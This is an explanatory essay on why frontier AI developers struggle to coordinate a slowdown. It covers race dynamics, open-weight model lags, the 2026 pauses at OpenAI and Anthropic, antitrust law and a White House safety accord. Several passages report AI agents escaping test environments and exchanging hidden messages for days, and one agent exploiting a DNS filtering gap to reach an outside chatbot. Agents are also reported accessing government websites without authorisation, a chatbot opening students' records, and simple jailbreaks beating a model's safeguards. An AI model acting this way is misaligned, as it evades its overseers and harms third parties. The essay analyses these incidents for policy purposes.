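Since few people can make such calculations reliably, Bostrom and his co-authors also suggest deferring to an institution or a majority vote. Under their slogan, "comply in action, defy in thought", an actor can keep believing the majority is wrong as long as it does what the majority decided. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together.

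This remedy is weak because a holdout may not comply. Bostrom and his co-authors imagine five countries voting on a project to alter the climate. Four promise to accept the result, but the fifth votes while intending to go ahead regardless. Deferring to national laws doesn't solve the problem either, because the country with the most favourable view of the project is the most likely to allow it.

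A vote could also go the wrong way if only those able to take the action can vote, since this excludes people who never developed the ability because they thought using it would be a bad idea. A vote among frontier developers would leave out anyone who had refused to build frontier models because of the danger, so it might well favour continuing. The principle is also meant for people pursuing the common good, so it gives little help with a company that accepts the danger for profit or one that expects its rivals to cheat.

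It is also unclear whether more conformity would have been good in the past, as Bostrom and his co-authors concede. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them would do no good, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and his co-authors reply that people may remember the successes of mavericks better than their failures. They add that people in earlier times may have been too deferential, in which case the curse would have helped to offset that.

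Similarly, if most AI developers greatly overestimated the danger, a holdout might provide benefits that the others had wrongly given up. The 2013 paper suggests such cases are possible but may be rare. The historical successes are also a poor guide to actions that could cause permanent catastrophe, because a society can benefit from many bold experiments only if it survives the ones that fail.

### More actors, and less careful ones

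So far, we have assumed that every actor is equally likely to continue. Carlsmith expects that as more actors become able to build dangerous systems, they will differ considerably in how careful they are. Some may be overconfident about their own systems or dismiss the harm that misaligned systems could do. Others may believe they have more to gain, or operate where regulation and legal liability are weak.

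A single careless actor can matter more than many careful ones. If nineteen actors each have an independent 1% chance of continuing, the chance that at least one continues is 17%. Adding a twentieth with a 50% chance raises it to 59%. Even if the other nineteen were certain to stop, it would still be 50%.

Carlsmith also worries that the most capable systems could end up with the least careful developers. Suppose two companies have equal resources, and one spends 30% of them on safety while the other spends 10%. If the rest goes into making their systems more capable, the second company can do in seven months what takes the first company nine. The first might cut its safety spending, or release a system that fails the company's own standards because it expects its rival's system to be even worse. If it does neither, it will gradually fall behind.

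He doesn't treat this as inevitable, because more responsible developers may also have more resources and talent. Some safety work also improves products, because few people want a system that ignores their instructions.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) provide a small piece of evidence in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They tested a Chinese open-weight model, made by Zhipu AI, that is very good at hacking. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, and safeguards against misuse are not the same as alignment. The less guarded model was also behind the frontier, so the less careful developer did not yet have the most capable systems.

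### How far behind a holdout is

A holdout that is well behind poses no immediate danger of building something worse than the leaders already have. Suppose the leading developers stop while their systems are still safe, and a dangerous system would take another four months of work at the usual pace. A holdout six months behind would need ten months to build one. The leaders could use that time to study the fault, strengthen their defences or negotiate with the holdout. But the holdout would catch up after six months, and the leaders might be reluctant to wait that long. If the leaders' existing systems were already dangerous, they would have only six months before the holdout had a dangerous system too.

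Anthropic used a lead in roughly this way in 2026. According to Fasano and his co-authors, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic initially gave it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. About five months after Anthropic announced the model, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which had similar abilities. The delay was useful, but it came from limiting release rather than halting development.

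Open-weight models give some idea of how long such leads last. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) tracks when a publicly available closed model first matched the scores of today's best open ones. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap will keep growing until somebody releases a better open model.

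The lag between open and closed models seems to be longer for hacking. In an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, Barry found that the open model GLM-5.3 performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months for slightly older open models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

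The leaders may be further ahead than most of these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

However, a holdout might be one of the leading companies. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a 72% probability that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. If nobody can be sure which of two companies has the better model, neither leads by enough to wait long for the other. The lag of open-weight models is therefore reassuring only if all the leading companies stop.

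### Why nobody can recall a released model

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can switch it off for everyone. Once the company publishes the weights, other people can copy them and run the model on their own computers. The company can remove the original download, but it can't control the copies or stop people from making more. People can also modify the model or bypass its safeguards, as The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* points out.

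An agreement to stop using a dangerous open-weight model would need the cooperation of everyone who had a copy, and nobody would know who they all were. Bogaart et al. describe an offline experiment in which GLM-5.3 found ways to attack six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A small criminal group could be a holdout at that price.

A halt to training would still help, because a released model doesn't become stronger by itself. But people could keep modifying it and building better tools around it. Timing also matters a great deal, because a few companies can keep a dangerous model under control if developers stop before releasing it, but not if they stop a week later. According to Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026), Washington debated a ban on open-weight models that summer and decided against it.

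### Whether the owners of the chips are enough

One reason for hope is that a halt may need few participants, because training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which few actors have. If only three actors could train such models, and each had an independent 10% chance of holding out, the chance of at least one holdout would be 27%, compared with 88% for twenty actors.

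Computing power is concentrated by country. Bogaart and her co-authors report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. These two governments could therefore restrict most of it, but they are rivals and might not agree to. The figures don't show how many companies control the chips.

Chip supply limits the use of a finished model as well as its training, but an open release can help a developer get around the limit on use. In July 2026, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it announced Kimi K3, because it didn't have enough computing power to meet demand. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that releasing the weights would let other organisations run the model on their own machines. An agreement among the few companies able to train such a model would not cover all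 the organisations able to run it.

The reply also weakens the longer a halt lasts. Carlsmith cites other researchers' estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that continues, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take 12,500 in two years. Small models improve quickly too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models able to run on consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year.

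Meanwhile, more chips become available. Bogaart and her co-authors estimate that the computing capacity added each year is about 2.5 times what was added the year before. If countries other than the United States and China continued to receive 18% of it, they would add nearly half as much next year as the whole world is adding this year. To remain effective, a halt would have to cover smaller and smaller amounts of computing power, so more actors would have to agree. Limits on chip sales and on research into better algorithms could slow this, but they would also make the agreement harder to reach.

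A developer can reduce the cost further through distillation, which means copying a stronger model by training on its outputs. In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House said that unauthorised copies fall short of the original but can perform comparably on some tests at a fraction of the cost. Lebovic (2026) disputes that they fall short, arguing in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that such models are no longer consistently worse.

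A company that relies on copying needs someone else to build the stronger model first. If the leaders stopped, it would run out of new models to copy, and a six-month lead over it could last much longer than six months. A holdout that could do the research itself would not slow down for this reason.

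## Why competing developers find it hard to stop

The leading developers depend least on anyone else's models and compete most closely with one another. Each has ordinary commercial reasons to keep going. A company that releases a risky system keeps the revenue but bears only part of any harm, and may earn more by releasing first.

### How competition makes caution expensive

Suppose a company could earn an extra $3 billion by releasing a system now instead of testing it for another six months. Releasing early adds a 1% chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so releasing early is a net loss for the world. But if the company would go bankrupt after paying $100 billion, its own expected loss is only $1 billion, and its expected net gain from releasing early is $2 billion.

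Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, warn that companies may give catastrophes too little weight for this reason. All three worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper. They also point out that accidents can hurt people who never bought the product. These bystanders can't respond to an unsafe product by refusing to buy it, as customers can. Hugging Face, the victim of the July 2026 attack, was a bystander in this sense because it had no part in running OpenAI's test.

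An early developer can win customers who later find it inconvenient to switch, and can secure scarce chips and researchers before its rivals. But Askell and her co-authors accept that going second can be better. A follower can build on the leader's research, see what customers want and wait until the rules are clearer. If these benefits are large in AI, companies gain less from speed and have less reason to cut corners. AI development may also have no end point, in which case companies would compete indefinitely to stay ahead. They would still benefit from speed, especially when the gaps between companies are small.

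Carlsmith adds that one company's risk-taking can push its rivals to take more risks too. Imagine two companies that each test new models for ten weeks and release them at about the same time. The first cuts its testing to eight weeks and gains a two-week lead. The second responds by cutting to six weeks, the first goes down to four, and the second matches it. Neither company is ahead any longer, but both now test their models for four weeks instead of ten.

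A company that would have been careful if its position were secure must then accept more risk or drop out. Askell and her co-authors think companies could keep cutting safety until even the winner barely benefits. In the worst case, a company might believe its own system was worse than no system, and release it anyway because it expected a rival's to be worse still.

### Why drug companies don't race to the bottom

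Carlsmith himself offers the drug industry as a counterexample, because competition to be first has not ruined drug safety. Following Askell and her co-authors, he suggests that customers, courts and regulators have raised the "bottom" to an acceptable level. Drug companies still race, but none can get ahead by going below that minimum. He writes that whether AI developers will behave differently is an empirical question that abstract models cannot settle.

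Askell and her co-authors give several reasons why the minimum level of safety may be lower in AI. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and its developer may not know either. Regulators need to understand the technology in detail, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can often move to another. Liability works only if the company survives the accident and the courts can keep up with the technology. They wrote when hardly any laws dealt specifically with AI, and some governments have since passed such laws.

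Another difference from drugs is that OpenAI's agents broke out in 2026 during tests and training, before the company had sold the research model to anyone. A regulator that examined only finished products would have acted too late. The example of drugs shows that competition need not ruin safety, but a minimum standard that worked as well for AI would have to cover what developers do inside their own laboratories.

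### What makes it easier to hold back

Companies might also agree on a minimum among themselves. Askell and her co-authors ask when a company would cooperate with a rival, by which they mean keeping its investment in safety at an acceptable level. The same reasoning applies to a halt. Let *a* be the company's payoff if both cooperate, *b* its payoff if it cooperates alone, *c* its payoff if only the rival cooperates, and *d* its payoff if neither does. If the company thinks the rival will cooperate with probability *p*, it should cooperate when:

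*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

Five changes make this more likely:

- The company becomes more confident that its rival will cooperate (a higher *p*).
- Cooperating together becomes more valuable (a higher *a*).
- Cooperating alone becomes less costly (a higher *b*).
- Taking advantage of a cooperative rival becomes less rewarding (a lower *c*).
- The outcome when neither cooperates becomes worse (a lower *d*).

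Some of these changes have more effect than others. In the earlier assurance game with risks of 20% and 30%, *a* is 0, *b* is −30, *c* is −10 and *d* is −26, and an actor had to be 29% sure that its rival would halt before halting itself. If somebody compensated a company for stopping alone, so that *b* rose by 2, the company would need to be only 17% sure. Making a joint halt more rewarding would have the same effect if *a* rose by 10. With these numbers, protecting whoever stops first takes a much smaller increase in payoff than rewarding everyone for stopping.

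Trust can also grow or collapse over time. A company that lets others see what it is doing gives them a reason to cooperate, and their cooperation gives it a reason to stay open. Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can reward restraint and retaliate against cheating. Askell and her co-authors therefore think models of a single decision are probably too pessimistic. But they expect cooperation to be harder when the leaders are close together, since a small breach could put one of them in front. A company might also break an agreement by accident, or keep to one so vague that its rivals can't tell it is complying.

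### OpenAI stops by itself

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed Astra's development and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, required both steps. The immediate cause was a test result rather than an incident, and OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

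On 18 August, OpenAI went further by announcing a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. The pause covered the company's largest planned run of this kind, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the July attack and Astra's test results as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI also moved resources into safety work.

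The slowdown did not keep Astra off the market for long. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September OpenAI had launched it as GPT-6 Astra, and customers were using it so heavily that the company temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. That demand gives some idea of how much business OpenAI would have lost by delaying longer.

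OpenAI paused frontier model training a second time after another incident, which the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 describes in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). On 20 September, an agent working on an information-retrieval task found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot outside its test environment. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and the alert reached human reviewers three minutes later. In July, agents had been exchanging messages for 11 days before the company noticed suspicious activity on its systems.

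OpenAI considered the September escape less serious than the earlier ones, but it still paused training, evaluation and tool use for its newest models. It also abandoned the training run that had produced the agent. That run already penalised this kind of escape, so the company planned to start a new one with more alignment measures. ChatGPT and other public products kept running. OpenAI said the pause lasted until 1 October.

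*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. On 28 September, during the second pause, the company held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The company released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

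OpenAI made all these decisions without waiting for a rival to do the same, and no law compelled it. They are good evidence that a company in a race can stop first. But one pause lasted about two weeks and the other 11 days, and the company kept selling its existing products throughout, so it gave up relatively little. It also had more reason than usual to stop, because another break-in by its agents would have brought more blame and perhaps more lawsuits. A year-long pause while competitors kept training would be a much harder test of a company's willingness to stop alone.

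The Preparedness Framework made a difference in August because it set out what OpenAI should do before Astra had harmed anyone. But a company can change rules it wrote for itself. eWeek reports that by 18 August OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules because it considered them out of date. Those changes might well make the rules stricter, but that was up to OpenAI.

### The chiefs agree

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies eventually signed, states that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but does not call for an immediate one. According to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), the letter had 1,134 signatures from staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google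 and Meta when it came out on 28 July.

The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Another signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need a way to coordinate. It probably did, because after July every developer could see that staff at other companies were worried too. But signatures from employees, even very senior ones, do not commit their companies to anything.

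In September, OpenAI began to discuss coordinating with other developers. On 9 September, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI would work with them on voluntary standards, "with or without government support". He wanted these standards to cover when development should slow or stop. Two days later, Siddiqui described a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had talked to staff about possibly coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. The report added that it might be difficult to get them to agree.

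Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He had objected to slowing down in 2023 because he didn't see what developers would do with the extra time. The models of that period were too weak for developers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones, and he compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Developers can learn much more from current models. Amodei now thinks that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to work on alignment.

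His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders with employee-like access.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. The second requires the whole industry, and Amodei noted that some forms of coordination would raise legal problems and need government support. He wrote that pacing means taking enough time to make models safe and having outsiders confirm it, not stopping training or technical progress.

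Two of his main rivals endorsed the essay within hours. Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right", according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would also give evaluators access. He later added that the company did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

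This is more than models of a race would predict, and it should have made each company more confident that the others wanted to slow down. But the company heads did not agree on a limit, a starting date or a response if a company failed to slow down. Altman made a specific promise about evaluators, but he and Musk supported a slower pace only in general terms.

Some observers questioned the motives behind the agreement. Berkowitz quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who accused Amodei of making a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. The accusation matters even if it is wrong, because a company that suspects a rival of using safety to protect its lead has less reason to follow that rival's example.

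 Musk's endorsement also had a commercial background, since Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres.

The developers also had a financial reason not to stop. ABC News reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing public share offerings that might break records. OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, but Anthropic went ahead with its offering in November.

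Actions by the other large developers are harder to find. Berkowitz reports no promise from Musk to slow xAI's own training. Senior staff at Google and Meta had signed the July letter, and Hassabis had said in January that he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Six companies, including Google, Meta and xAI's owner SpaceX, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from late September. Auditors may make a company more careful, but hiring them doesn't by itself slow the company down. Any of these companies could have slowed its training without announcing it, but a secret slowdown would give its rivals no reason to do the same.

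### Anthropic delays without an incident

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said no specific incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment.

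As a second, experimental measure, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work to make later models more capable. The delay addresses Amodei's worry that AI is speeding up its own development.

Earlier in the year, after its models escaped from test environments, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams, froze part of its reinforcement learning and paused non-essential training, 北京商报 reports. The November delay is more unusual than the pauses at OpenAI because Anthropic had no new incident to respond to.

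| Measure in 2026 | Alone or together | Binding? | Did an incident cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI slows Astra, 7 August | Alone | Only under its own rules | No, test results did |
| OpenAI pauses some training, 18 August | Alone | No | Partly, along with test results |
| Anthropic and OpenAI promise access for evaluators, 12 September | Separate promises | No | Partly, in Anthropic's case |
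| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation, 20 September to 1 October | Alone | No | Yes |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Alone | No | No, test results did |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, announced 30 November | Alone | No | No |
| Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait, announced 30 November | Alone | No, an experiment | Amodei named none |

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the November delay set Anthropic back. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. Evaluators embedded in the company could settle such questions.

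Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). If companies can slow down without frightening their shareholders, one of the usual reasons for continuing is weaker than it looks. But this was a single reaction, less than two weeks after the shares began trading, and investors may have judged that a six-week delay would make little difference to profits.

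Amodei still does not want a halt. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because of AI's benefits and the danger of authoritarian states building it first. He believes that developers can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Infeasibility is a coordination problem, but rejecting a halt as undesirable is a considered choice. If Anthropic would refuse a joint halt even when everyone else accepted, its failure to halt is not a coordination failure. It could still be a coordination failure if Anthropic slows down less than it would like because others might not slow down.

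### How much time the delays buy

Amodei describes six weeks as a very substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project assess delay differently, using a model to estimate how far each measure would push back particular levels of AI capability (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

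| Measure | What it delays | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay of six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |

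The figures for the 14-day wait assume that Anthropic keeps to it throughout the period when AI rapidly accelerates its own development. For the longer wait, which Amodei proposed as a legal requirement, the forecasters generously assumed that it would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. All the figures are medians of wide ranges, and Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay.

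Delaying pretraining by six weeks can slow progress by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. When pretraining starts in January, Anthropic can use whatever its researchers have learned since November. A waiting period has more effect than a single delay because it applies again each time a stronger model appears and limits the use of that model for research.

The two ways of measuring the pretraining delay measure different things. A competitor might gain several weeks to release a better product, even if the delay hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives. The delay could also be worth more than two or three days to safety if Anthropic uses the six weeks to protect its weights from theft or to fix faults it would otherwise have trained into the next model.

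Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but in the forecasters' model even the 60–90-day wait gains no more than about five months. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, but he supports the waiting period as a first step and as practice for longer ones. The forecasts depend on AI greatly accelerating its own development soon. If that doesn't happen, the figures could be quite different, though developers would have more time anyway.

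### Whether competition can raise standards

Amodei thinks that competition can also improve safety, in what he calls a "race to the top". One company can adopt a responsible practice and make others want to copy it by showing that it is compatible with commercial success. He doesn't mean a race to build safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind. Rivals can also use the company's published safety research, and the public can use the company's accounts of the risks to demand more from every developer.

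Amodei's best example is recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Skilled researchers are scarce, so a company that ignored their preferences could lose the people it needs to compete. Customers and journalists can have a similar influence. In the terms used by Askell and her co-authors, this pressure reduces both what a company loses by being careful alone and what it gains by being careless.

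The September promises fit this account. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, and Altman said the same day that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators. However, OpenAI had already let outside investigators into its offices in August to study the July attack, so Anthropic may not deserve all the credit. Amodei's account of recruitment also comes from the company it benefits most, and rivals may have had their own reasons for changing.

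Pauses are harder to spread between companies than practices like giving evaluators access. Giving evaluators access means some trouble and some loss of privacy, but a company that delays for long could lose the lead that attracts researchers and customers. Recruits and customers can also reward only what they can see, and the pace of a company's training is mostly hidden from them. OpenAI paused first, in response to its own tests and incidents, and Anthropic delayed its pretraining more than three months later. When Anthropic's delay became public, Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, asked whether anyone else would do the same. In the first week of December, it was still too early to know.

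Amodei also acknowledges that a company has more influence over its rivals when it leads, but that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic therefore draws others into two races, one towards higher standards and one towards superintelligence. He thinks the higher standards don't justify the faster race, because even Anthropic's are far below what superintelligence would require. He also notes Amodei's admission that a company can raise standards from second place, though less effectively. If so, Anthropic could slow down somewhat without losing all its influence.

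Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on what would have happened without Anthropic. If its rivals would have advanced just as quickly, its example may have made them safer while doing little harm. If it has made them hurry, better evaluators and safety research have to make up for the lost time. The events of 2026 can't show which is true, because nobody can observe how OpenAI or Google would have behaved without a competitor like Anthropic.

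A company's confidence in its own standards can also become a reason to continue. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post defended Anthropic's position with rough numbers. Suppose a company thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if it leads and a 60% chance if someone else does. By that estimate, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. But a rival that trusts itself just as much will reach the same conclusion, and both will continue. Each might put the chance at 90% if both slowed down, but still not slow down unless it believed the other would too.

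## Whether a government can bind its own developers

A government could give each company the assurance it lacks by ordering all of them to slow down. If OpenAI knew that the law held Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI to the same limit, it could obey without losing ground to them. Such an order is the best answer to commercial competition, because the companies wouldn't have to trust one another or even agree about the danger.

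The two-actor model suggests roughly how large a penalty would have to be. At risks of 5% and 8%, the actors were in a prisoner's dilemma. Continuing was better than halting by 5 if the other actor halted and by 11 if it continued, so a penalty of more than 11 that was certain to be imposed would make both halt. An actor that saw no danger could gain at most 14 by continuing, so a penalty above 14 would stop it too. If regulators caught only one violation in four, the penalties would have to be four times as large. The government has an easier job in an assurance game, because neither actor wants to restart once both have stopped. A credible date for both to stop might be enough.

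### What can go wrong

Legislation is slow compared with AI development. In September 2026, Amodei feared that a far more dangerous group of agents could appear within six to twelve months. A legislature could easily spend that long on one bill, and an agency would then need time to write detailed rules and hire people who understand the technology.

Officials also depend on the companies for information. August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, describes auditing a university chatbot that was meant to answer general questions, such as ones about the academic calendar, but had started opening students' personal records. The university's engineers fixed the fault when they saw the access logs, but nobody officially recorded it, and August learned of it only because the university had chosen to commission an audit. A regulator can't respond to an incident it never hears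 about, and a company has a reason to keep quiet if reporting an incident might lead to a halt.

Officials may disagree with developers about what an incident shows. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, on the fear that AI could harm people: "I think this is becoming a panic." A government that thinks the danger is small has no reason to impose a halt. Its refusal would then be deliberate, even if its developers were stuck in a coordination failure that it could have ended.

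Lobbying can weaken a rule or prevent it. In October, venture capitalists and founders at an industry event in San Francisco were delighted with the White House's hands-off approach, according to ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026). Companies that want regulation can also propose flawed rules. After Anthropic's draft text for a federal AI law leaked, its CEO, Dario Amodei, admitted that the company should not have presented it as if it were a complete bill and that the draft's provisions for overriding state law were too broad, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He denied that Anthropic had given up on stricter regulation.

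Finally, a national rule does not bind foreign developers, so a government may fear that imposing one would only help them catch up. Amodei proposes combining regulation at home with measures to slow China down. He wants to block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, stop Chinese developers from renting foreign data centres remotely, and protect American models from theft and distillation. If these measures work, the United States can delay longer without being overtaken, but they don't give China a reason to delay as well.

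### Why companies may need permission

A government can also help by allowing competitors to agree to slow down together, which the law might otherwise forbid. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so such an agreement carries legal risk. The Act does not prevent a company from slowing down by itself, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

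The antitrust risk depends on what the developers agree to do. If two developers share safety research or adopt the same tests, they still compete on everything else, and they can argue that customers get better products. If they agree to release nothing new for six months, customers have less choice, and a court might treat the agreement as a cartel limiting output.

Good intentions may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a professional rule against competing on price by arguing that such competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this, because a defendant cannot justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. A court might decide that preventing a catastrophe is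 different, but a company's lawyers could not be sure of that in advance.

Congress could remove the doubt by exempting certain safety agreements from antitrust law. More modestly, the Justice Department could tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. A government could also impose the limit itself, so companies would not need an agreement with their rivals. Antitrust law generally lets competitors lobby together, so five developers could lawfully ask for a compulsory pause even if they could not lawfully agree among themselves to pause.

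Companies given an antitrust exemption to discuss how fast to develop AI could also use their meetings to discuss prices or ways to keep out smaller competitors. Keeping the exemption narrow and having officials at the meetings would reduce this risk.

### "Agree not to build it"

In September, Amodei asked for an antitrust exemption so that developers could hold the safety talks needed to coordinate a slowdown. Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March, refused. He replied that companies worried about superintelligence could simply "agree not to build it" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He told the companies to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop asking for an approval process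 that would replace product liability.

凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026) reports that Sacks told Bloomberg that making safe products is a basic duty, and that the companies seemed to be bargaining over it. He agreed with Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that developers could face civil or even criminal cases if they released unsafe technology. He opposed an industry-wide slowdown but thought companies should slow themselves down when necessary. On the same day, Trump dismissed fears of runaway AI and called the push for a slowdown politically motivated.

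Sacks is right that a company can act alone without waiting for Congress, and the pauses at OpenAI support this. His advice is less helpful to a company that would slow down only if its rivals did. Taken literally, it tells competitors to make the kind of agreement that antitrust law may forbid. His encouragement might suggest that the administration would not sue, but what an adviser says does not bind the Justice Department, and states and private companies can also bring antitrust cases. He also called the industry a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic. If he is right, an agreement between the two would cover the frontier, but it would also look more like a cartel.

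Liability applies to every developer without requiring a new agency. But it comes after the harm, and a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. Liability also has to cover behaviour inside the laboratory. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased model, so a rule about defective products might not apply to them. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability, and would not let a company escape liability just by complying with the regulations.

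The two sides are closer on audits. Sacks said standards for transparency and auditing would be a good idea if the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies, but he questioned whether METR is.

### The White House Accord

Two weeks later, the administration brought the companies together for an agreement of its own. On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

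- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it is aligned, during both training and deployment.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

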